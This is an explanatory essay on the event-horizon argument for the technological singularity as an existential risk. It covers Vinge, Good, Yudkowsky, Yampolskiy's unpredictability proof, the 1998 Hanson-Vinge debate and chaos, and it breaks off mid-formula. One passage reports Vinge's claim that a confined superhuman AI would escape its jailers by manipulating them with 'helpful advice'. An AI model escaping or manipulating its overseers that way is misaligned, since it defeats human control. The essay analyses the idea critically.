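# The technological singularity as a source of existential risk: the event-horizon argument and its critics

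## What is the event-horizon argument?

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change, usually driven by minds more intelligent than any human's, breaks with everything earlier. Writers disagree about when it might come, whether it would be good, and whether the idea makes sense. The event-horizon argument holds that people cannot foresee what will happen once machines out-think them, and that this is itself a reason to fear for humanity's survival. It is named after the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which no outside observer can see.

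An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, a definition close to the one Brundage (2015) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This is a less demanding standard, because software with fairly ordinary abilities might meet it by being cheap and plentiful. Evidence that transformative AI is near is therefore not necessarily evidence that superintelligence is near.

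### From an obituary to a black hole

The term "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The account is a single sentence in Ulam's words and does not mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value over and over again, but Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase technically. Ulam also writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its course,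 were "amazingly correct", but the new calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the survival of man "depends on the early construction" of such a machine (the first quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*), so he was not mainly issuing a warning.

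Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, introduced the comparison to a black hole. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. There, in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in its *Singularity* entry, he wrote that when people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point as impossible to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said that science-fiction writers could no longer set a realistic story more than a century ahead unless they put a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In 2001, Vinge said that von Neumann had meant progress so advanced that the situation becomes unknowable, whereas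 he himself saw the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental cause.

A black hole forms when a very heavy dying star collapses until its gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The Long Now Foundation, explaining Vinge's metaphor, describes the event horizon as the region where light disappears from view and the singularity as the point at the centre. It quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that at this point "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge's 1983 sentence refers to the centre, but the argument depends on the horizon. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, explains that people cannot foresee what follows a singularity, just as they cannot see into a black hole from outside.

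The comparison with a black hole is limited in two ways. First, a real event horizon hides the inside from observers who stay outside, whereas the people alive at a technological singularity would go through it and find out, day by day, what was there. The comparison can therefore show at most that people living before the event cannot see past it, which is partly true of any forecast. A forecaster's prediction horizon, meaning the time beyond which that forecaster can say nothing useful about a given question, also moves forward as the forecaster does. Second, some information about a black hole is available from outside. In general relativity, an outsider can still measure its mass, charge and spin, and Vinge told Wired in 2012 that the term had seemed apt because only a few types of information come out of a black hole. The analogy therefore supports the claim that people before the singularity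 can predict very little about what follows, but not the claim that they can predict nothing.

Strong unpredictability means that nothing about the world after the singularity can be known in advance. Weak unpredictability means that it is harder to foresee than past change was. Vinge wavered between the two. He called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable" in a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, but only "in some sense unknowable" in 2001. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (Ottinger, 2011), he said that the consequences are "essentially unknowable" but the run-up is not, and that people can affect how things turn out. Critics pressed him on the difference in a 1998 debate, part of which survives as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*.

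### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge (1993) gave the fullest early statement of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than building AI from scratch. He expected one of the four routes to succeed between 2005 and 2030.

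The argument for a break in history rests on an analogy with evolution. Animals solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection does, because each solution has to be tried in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals. The singularity is then the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

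Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which are human-like but run very fast, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of thinking at dog level would ever add up to one human insight. The distinction matters for prediction because people could in principle reach a merely fast mind's conclusions, given enough time, but might never reach those of a strongly superhuman mind. Even so, Vinge said that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, which seems inconsistent with the idea that guessing is hopeless.

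Vinge discussed Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not expect it to be docile, and argued that it would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought confinement would fail too, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later give them some "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. None of this depends on the future being unknowable, since the argument makes a fairly definite prediction about how a clever captive would behave.

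The essay also describes what would happen if the singularity never came, a passage its admirers quote less often. Vinge wrote that hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the design work needed to keep it going. There would be some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

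### Three schools that do not fit together

By 2007, people were using "the singularity" to mean several different things. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its dangers, distinguished three schools of thought and attributed to each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that people underestimate future change. They intuitively expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lives, but technological advances speed up further advances. The school's strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies, including AI, with fair precision.

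The event horizon is Vinge's school of thought about the singularity. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a technology that improves on brains will make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after superhuman minds is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Similarly, to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move next, you would have to play chess at its level.

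The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn improve intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

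The core claims support one another, but the strong claims cannot all be true. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. As Yudkowsky points out, this contradicts both the event-horizon claim that nobody can describe 2099 and the intelligence-explosion claim that progress will outpace the old curve once the minds doing the research run at the speed of transistors. These two claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who says that AI will improve quickly and become enormously powerful has predicted a good deal about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

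Vinge's essay draws on all three schools, taking its date from hardware trends, its mechanism from Good and its conclusion from the event-horizon school. This is consistent only if the hardware trend is reliable up to the singularity but not after it, and a defender of the argument needs to explain why the trend would fail at that point.

### Four shapes of growth

"Accelerating" and "runaway" also describe several kinds of growth that mathematicians distinguish. Suppose four quantities all stand at 100 today and initially grow at a rate of 2 a year.

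| Growth | Rule | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 49 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 2 every year | 150 | 190 | 198 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Exponential | constant 2% a year, compounded continuously | 165 | 246 | 266 | 272 | 739 | 5,460 |
| Hyperbolic | percentage rate rises in proportion to size | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | infinite | – | – |
| Logistic | near-exponential at first, ceiling at 1,000 | 162 | 232 | 248 | 252 | 506 | 904 |

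Linear growth, also called additive growth, slows in percentage terms, from 2% at the start to 1% by year 50. With exponential growth, the quantity doubles about every 35 years for as long as the growth continues. It becomes enormous but never reaches infinity, and no year on the curve differs in kind from any other.

Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by year 50, and it does not show what replaces it. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry defines the mathematical term in this sense, as a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and no longer yields meaningful results.

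Forecasters can learn little from early data about whether growth is exponential or logistic. After 25 years, the logistic value is 162 and the exponential value is 165, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After 200 years, the logistic value is about a sixth of the exponential one.

Of the four, only hyperbolic growth contains a singularity, so anyone who bases the argument on growth reaching one needs evidence that growth is hyperbolic. The argument can also be based on minds we cannot out-think, which requires no growth curve and would apply even to one superhuman mind in an economy growing at 2% a year.

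### The argument in steps

With those distinctions made, the event-horizon argument comes to this:

1. Machines more intelligent than humans will arrive, or technological growth will run away. Support might come from the long record of human growth, or from AI research that feeds on itself fast enough to explode. Linear progress, or a ceiling on growth, would count against the runaway. How soon any of it could happen is a separate question.
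2. Either development defeats human prediction. This turns on why superhuman minds should make the future unpredictable, and on whether growth becomes chaotic as it nears a singularity, so that tiny differences in the starting point swamp any forecast.
3. What people cannot predict, they cannot steer.
4. Change of that size, with nobody steering, threatens humanity's survival. Steps 3 and 4 stand or fall with whether an unpredictable future means an existential risk.

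Step 2 gives the argument its name, and it has to be strong enough to support step 3. If superhuman minds only make the future harder to foresee, people may still foresee enough to steer, as sailors did for centuries with poor forecasts. If people can foresee nothing at all, steering does look hopeless, but that is a much stronger claim and needs a much better argument than a comparison with black holes.

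### Past the horizon, or on the eve

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is the most prominent user of this vocabulary today, and he has used it in more than one way. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* says, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A physical event horizon is both a limit on sight and a point of no return, and Altman meant the second, that the process had begun and would not reverse. He certainly did not mean that he could no longer see ahead, because the essay goes on to forecast systems that work out novel insights in 2026, perhaps robots doing real-world tasks in 2027, and a 2030s in which people still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit", which is close to the opposite of what Vinge meant. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which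 is a fair description of an exponential curve, and no point on an exponential curve is a horizon.

The forecast for 2026 held up. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of a later Altman interview, opens by reporting that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption. In the interview itself, Altman says that hardly any expert in AI or mathematics foresaw in January how far the models would get by December. This is weak unpredictability, since the direction of progress could be predicted a year ahead but not how far it would go.

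That interview, a podcast released on 6 December 2026, is also the source of the newer phrase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman sided with what he called "the SF crowd" (SF is San Francisco), who believe that "we are on the eve of the singularity". On this view, the decisive change is close but has not happened yet. This is compatible with the event-horizon phrase, since whatever falls into a black hole crosses the horizon before it reaches the singularity. But between those two remarks, on another podcast in mid-2026, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity", according to The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*. That contradicts the later claim that the singularity is still ahead, so he is plainly not using the word for a date that anyone could check.

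Altman does come near the event-horizon argument in the December interview. He said the order in which inventions arrive will probably be very unpredictable, though the trend "seems certain". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as wanting a limit on how far models may exceed people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", because things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control". These are steps 2 and 3 of the argument, except that Altman says only that control "may" be harder, and he assumes people can avoid losing their ability to understand and predict. Vinge did not think they could avoid it. In 1993 he wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that laws against it merely ensure that someone else gets there first.

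## Why would superhuman minds make the future unpredictable?

The usual answer is that nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than their own will do. In *Event Horizon Thesis* (2012), steven0461, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, summarizes the reasoning. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. You are not one, so you cannot always predict it.

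The doubtful step in the argument is that anyone who can predict a mind can equal it, but chess shows why people find this convincing. If you could predict which move Deep Blue would choose in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue against a grandmaster by making those moves yourself. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, concludes that programmers who write a program that plays superhuman chess give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

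The argument is about what people can work out beforehand without a machine's help. With that help, a complete beginner can predict every move of a deterministic chess program by running a second copy and letting the copy move first. This method offers little reassurance about a superintelligence, because the copy would also be a superintelligence, and the forecaster would have to build it and switch it on to get the forecast.

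### Guessing the move and guessing the winner

An amateur who correctly guessed a champion program's next move nine times in ten would be doing remarkably well. If each guess succeeds or fails independently, that amateur will get every move of a 40-move game right about once in 68 games. An amateur who is right four times in ten will do so about once in eight thousand trillion games. Yet either amateur can predict before the game starts that the program will beat its human opponent, and these days that prediction will almost always be right.

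Vingean uncertainty means that as a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The encyclopaedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* explains how both can be true of Deep Blue. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they understood how it chose them. They knew it would try to steer the game towards positions it ranked highly, and that it ranked winning positions highest.

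*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents the same point as a puzzle about chess. If a weak player tries to guess the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and then that of a lesser grandmaster in the same position, both guesses will be identical, because the weak player can only name the move that looks best. Believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change the guess, but it does predict that he will win when the two grandmasters meet. Believing that someone is much cleverer than you is mostly a prediction about the outcome they will reach, and includes very little about how they will reach it.

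A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins behave the same way. Nobody can predict a single fair toss, but 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time, and a coin is not intelligent. The commenter is right that a predictable total with unpredictable steps does not prove intelligence. But the forecast about coins works because nothing steers the tosses, so heads and tails roughly cancel out, whereas the forecast that a chess program will win depends on the program picking its moves for their effects. If you replaced those moves with random legal ones, they would be at least as hard to guess, but the program would lose nearly every game.

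Yudkowsky's summary of the event-horizon school uses the Deep Blue example to support the claim that the future after superhuman AI is absolutely unpredictable. The example supports that claim about actions, but it suggests that results can be predicted.

Chess is an unusually easy case, however, because Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal and the rules limit it to legal moves. If people asked a vastly capable system to eliminate malaria, they may be able to predict that malaria will disappear and still have no idea what the system will do to mosquitoes, wetlands or people along the way. Their forecast could be correct and still leave out most of what they care about. This is a much better defense of the event-horizon argument than the claim that nobody can know anything.

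### Does Yampolskiy's proof cover results?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the argument from intelligence into a formal impossibility result. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

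1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The conclusion about being equally smart follows only if the person in the supposition can predict every decision. Anyone can predict a chess program's reply when it has only one legal move, without being as good at chess as the program. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction. It shows that each person will fail to predict some decisions, but not how many, or whether they will be important ones. Yampolskiy accepts this, and writes that unpredictability still allows statistical forecasts that beat chance.

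The proof also assumes that the person works out the predictions unaided. If a superintelligence announced its decisions in advance and always kept its word, anyone who believed it could predict those decisions perfectly, even without great intelligence. The proof doesn't rule out such a system. Whether people could build one, and know that they had, is a practical question that can't be settled by defining "smarter".

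The same proof does not work for results. A person who can accurately predict what a superintelligence will achieve can't necessarily achieve the same things, just as a patient may predict that a good surgeon will remove an appendix safely without being able to perform the operation. The contradiction arises for actions because a person can copy an action once they know it, whereas knowing a result is not enough to reproduce it. Yampolskiy's own examples fit this reading. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide at each turn, but could predict that the systems would try to win.

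Yampolskiy's contradiction does apply when the result to be predicted is itself a piece of thinking, such as a proof, a design or a recipe. Anyone who could predict the full text of a proof would already have the proof. Such forecasts include much of what people would like to know about a technological future, namely what someone will invent. But they were just as impossible when all the inventors were human. Nobody in 1900 could have described a working transistor in full detail without inventing it. This limit on prediction therefore gives no reason to expect a sudden break when the inventors become superhuman.

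Yampolskiy also proposes measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system. This is plausible for actions, but chess ratings show that the result of a contest becomes less surprising on average as the gap grows. The Elo system gives each player a number, and the expected score between any two players can be calculated from their numbers. If we ignore draws, learning who won a game between equal players provides one bit of information, as a coin toss does. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about 91% of the time, and learning the result provides an average of 0.44 bits. With a gap of 800 points, it provides 0.08 bits.

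Some of the paper's supporting evidence comes from computer science and has little to do with intelligence. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. That holds for a collection of very stupid programs as much as for clever ones, and it does not stop anyone from proving things about a particular program. Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that you can find out what some processes will do only by running them. Yet the same paper reports a finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld that some processes of that kind become predictable if one asks only about their large-scale behaviour. (Chaos is a separate source of unpredictability and requires no minds at all.)

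Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. His proof does not establish that complete safety is impossible, because a system is safe only if certain results never happen, and the proof does not cover results. He is more persuasive when he remarks informally that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, that most of them have harmful side effects, and that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Someone who knows a goal only in such terms can predict little from it.

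### The debate of 1998

Vinge's critics had already argued with him over most of this in 1998. Robin Hanson, an economist then at Berkeley, thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for technological optimists. In earlier conversations, the objection Vinge had met most often was that people could not build machines of human intelligence at all. He noticed that this group mostly accepted that such machines were possible and disputed the claim that they would be unknowable.

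Bostrom separated three claims that people were making under the name "singularity": that technological progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that minds far beyond ours will exist (superintelligence), and that we cannot know what comes afterwards (unpredictability). The claims are independent, so the first two could be true and the third false. Bostrom thought it only a verbal question whether that would still count as a singularity, but he regretted that people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the term, including "prediction horizon", and credits Bostrom with first identifying the three main groups.

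Bostrom also pointed out that if the strong claim is true, nobody has any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody can tell what difference any present action will make. This does not refute the claim, since a discouraging claim may be true. But nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also recommend precautions, because recommending a precaution assumes that people can foresee at least some of its effects.

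Bostrom thought that people could foresee a great deal about the future by considering what a superintelligence would value. The builders of the first superintelligence can influence its values, and its technology will give it great power to make the world fit them. Its intelligence alone would not lead it to change its most fundamental values. The world should therefore settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each of which maximizes some value that influential people plausibly hold. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because events that get onto one of these tracks stay on it to the end. He considered a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it is hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

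This argument works like the chess argument, with a superintelligence's values in place of the aim of winning, and the forecast is only as good as our knowledge of those values. In 1998, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would get unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake. That now looks too optimistic. Deep Blue's programmers could read its goal in its code, but developers of today's large models train them on data and feedback, and then have to infer from their behaviour what goals, if any, the models have. Bostrom also admitted that knowing the values might not tell us much. A person who knew that a superintelligence's goal was to maximise pleasure in the universe would still not know which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what it would be like to live in that universe.

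We can make a few predictions about a superintelligence without knowing its values, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which would make sense whether it wanted park benches or pleasure. An Arbital passage that Yampolskiy quotes illustrates this with an imaginary alien machine. If we found superconducting cables in it, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Such predictions are general, but it would be important to know even just that a superintelligence would want most of the available energy and matter.

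### Goldfish, insects and fog

Vinge liked to say that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Hanson replied that this assumes no creature can understand minds a few levels above its own. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot understand anything abstractly, whereas humans have general language and can reason about things they have never met. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express and compute a huge range of things, and humans are already general. New minds might well require new concepts, but Hanson saw little reason to think these couldn't be explained to us, and he noted how much people had learned about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously.

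Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, compared the gap between humans and their successors to the gap between an old computer and a new one. The new machine has more memory and runs faster, but it is still the same kind of thing, whereas a wristwatch is not. In the open discussion, Hal Finney added that lower animals predict humans better than the analogy suggests. A butterfly knows nothing of human affairs, but it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is often accurate enough. Lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with people, without understanding them.

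I find Hanson persuasive on whether we could understand such minds, but to predict what they will do, we would have to understand them in time. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a hypothetical captive that thinks a million times faster than its jailers. A day of its thinking would take a person about 2,700 years to work through. Even if every step were perfectly intelligible, the jailers could not finish in time to learn what the captive would do tomorrow. Finney's insect example has a similar weakness. The butterfly's rule works on a child with a net but fails against a farmer who sprays the field, which is when the butterfly most needs a forecast.

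Hanson accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict, but he saw no sharp horizon, only vision that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". (He also doubted that smarter machines would make progress accelerate much, but that is a dispute about growth.) If foresight fades gradually, as he argued, then proceeding more slowly and studying the future more carefully can extend it a little.

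Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, asked what "unpredictable" means. We don't usually require certainty to call an event predictable. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. The future is unpredictable in Vinge's strong sense only if we have no reason to think any possibility more likely than another. Nielsen thought that idea ridiculous, because we can at least rule out some possibilities.

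Physics limits what a superintelligence could do. If nothing can send a signal faster than light, a superintelligence cannot either. Nielsen described how, in 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. We may therefore be able to discover more limits on future technology from existing physics. Computer science provides other limits. The problem called Succinct Circuit Value is to find the output of a logical circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe, and computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer, however clever its program, can solve the problem efficiently in general.

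These limits leave a great deal open. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so we know that no ship will get there in under four years by Earth's clocks, but not whether anyone will send one, or why. Nielsen conceded that the constraints he had described were arguably not the interesting ones, and was unsure whether people could say much about future societies and economies. Physicists have also been wrong about limits before. Another Arbital passage, quoted by Yampolskiy, argues that we can be fairly confident no mind will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because we know where the rules of chemistry come from. But the passage adds that nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do with much the same brains, and that we may not be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.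 The outcomes we can confidently rule out are in fields we understand well. Human psychology is not one of those fields, so a superintelligence that dealt with people would have plenty of room for moves that nobody had thought of.

Sandberg complained that many discussions simply stop at "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", much as religious believers may stop at the will of God. Hanson repeated this in his own comment, added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even attempting an analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. The complaint does not show that the strong claim is false, but it suggests that the claim had received so little testing because its believers thought testing was pointless.

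### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two propositions. He held that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some more years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second proposition is weak unpredictability with the added claim that the difference is qualitative. Vinge called this the mild form of his claim and thought it still very credible. He also said that he had used the image of a singularity to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, and had never meant that anything would become infinite.

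Hanson argued that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels in a general way, and Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" in reply. Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong version, but he said a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. On this view, a superhuman being might have a conscious part not much deeper than a human's, which based its decisions on vast unconscious processing. It might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People can get along with someone like that, and even predict them to some extent, without knowing where the intuitions come from.

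Vinge said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition is gradual "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". Speculation can save lives only if some guesses are better than others, so in practice he had sided with Bostrom. Within two days of the start of the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally. They still disagreed about timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

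That is a considerable retreat from "completely unknowable", and it means that the best-known defender of the event-horizon argument could not argue for its strong premise. Vinge kept the intuition, though. In a 2008 interview published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people were, and he repeated his comparison with a goldfish, which could not understand what he and the interviewer were doing that afternoon. He does not seem to have found an argument for the strong premise by then.

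Some participants in 1998 suggested that "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity", because a horizon recedes as you approach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see it that way, but he preferred "singularity" for two reasons. First, "horizon" suggested to him the technological changes of the past, which flexible human minds had managed to absorb, and he expected this change to be larger, more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, talking about people moving towards a horizon assumes that the same people arrive, and Vinge was not sure that they would. It seemed odd to him to say that a four-cell embryo that grows into a child has simply been enhanced, because the change is so large.

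The embryo is an awkward example for the strong claim, because it changes about as much as anything we know of, yet any midwife can predict the outcome fairly well. The embryo itself can't, but that is because it can't predict anything. How much something will change is a separate question from how well people can foresee the change, and both of Vinge's reasons for preferring "singularity" concern the size of the change.

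### Proofs that nobody foresaw

In 1998, no machine could outthink people at anything as open-ended as research, so nobody could test these claims on one. AI systems proved mathematical results in 2026 that people had not found, and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check.

For such checking, a person or machine writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language. A fairly small program then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If every step passes, the theorem holds, however strange the argument looks. People still have to read the theorem's statement to make sure it says what they think it says, but they do not have to trust the system that found the proof or know how it did so.

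A mind can be much better than yours at finding things and still produce results you can verify, because checking is often far easier than finding. For example, 2^67 − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is not prime. To discover that by hand, you would need either some clever theory or a very long search. But once someone tells you that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, you can confirm it with pencil and paper in an afternoon.

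So far, the evidence from mathematics favours Hanson over the goldfish analogy. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof, study it and use its methods elsewhere, whereas no goldfish could check a human proof, even with a machine's help. However, people may know from a checked proof that a theorem is true and still not see why, especially if the proof is very long and contains no idea that they can easily extract. Hanson expected people to be able to grasp the concepts of cleverer minds, not just certify their output. These systems also learned their mathematics from human writing and state their results in human terms. Their success shows that people can follow minds that surpass them within a shared language, but it is much weaker evidence about what Vinge called strongly superhuman minds, which might have little use for our concepts.

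People who followed AI closely could predict that the systems would solve more and harder mathematical problems, just as a spectator can predict that a chess program will win. But how far the systems got within the year surprised nearly all the experts, as Altman remarked. Yampolskiy's contradiction applies fully to the content of the proofs, since a mathematician who could have predicted a proof line by line could have published it first. People could safely predict some limits, however. No system, however clever, would find two whole numbers whose squares are in the ratio of two to one, because the ancient Greeks had proved that there are none.

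Mathematics is also about the safest subject in which to be surprised, because people can take their time checking a proof and discard it if it is wrong, and it has no effect in the meantime. A plan for reorganising an economy or persuading someone cannot be checked this way. People might follow every step of the reasoning and still have to carry out the plan to learn whether it works. Even in mathematics, understanding a result afterwards is sometimes too late. When unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in existing encryption, experts could study the weaknesses afterwards, but anyone who had relied on that encryption to protect a secret would have needed to foresee them.

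## Does growth become chaotic as it nears a singularity?

Chaos could make the future unpredictable even if no machine ever became smarter than people. A chaotic system follows fixed rules with no randomness, but tiny differences in its starting state grow until any forecast becomes unreliable. If technological growth became chaotic as it sped up, the event-horizon argument would have a mathematical basis that did not depend on what superhuman minds are like.

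### Maxwell's watershed

In February 1873, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote in *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will* that a small error in the data sometimes produces only a small error in the result, as with the larger movements of the solar system. In other situations, a difference too small to notice can lead to a completely different outcome. His examples include a boulder loosened by frost and balanced high on a slope, a spark that starts a forest fire and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". Similarly, an imperceptible deviation at the top of a watershed can determine which of two valleys a traveller enters. Maxwell called these situations singular points, but they share only a name with the finite-time singularity of a growth equation, where a curve reaches infinity.

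In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", and cites Maxwell to show how tiny changes can have enormous effects. He compares the arrival of superintelligent AI to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger, where the explosion will clearly be devastating even though nobody can predict when the atom will decay. He concludes that people must act before the process passes beyond human control.

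The bomb is an example of weak unpredictability, since only its timing is unknown. Maxwell's conclusion was also milder than Wood's. He wrote that singular points are isolated and "form no appreciable fraction of the continuous course of our existence", so people can often predict human conduct, especially that of crowds. Wood therefore needs a reason to think that the arrival of AI is one of these singular points. Maxwell added that all great human achievements depend on taking advantage of singular states when they occur. If an imperceptible push can decide the outcome, a deliberate one can too, provided somebody knows which way to push. This supports Wood's advice to act early more than it supports his definition.

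### How chaos limits a forecast

A rock on a ridge magnifies a small difference once. A chaotic system keeps on magnifying small differences while staying within a limited range of states. On average, and for as long as the error is small compared with that range,

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

Here error(0) is the error in the starting measurement and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. The limited range is essential to the definition because differences can also grow exponentially in systems that aren't chaotic. If two savings accounts start with £100 and £101 and both earn 5% a year, the gap between them grows exponentially but is always 1% of the smaller balance.

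A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Putting that tolerance on the left of the equation and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / error(0))

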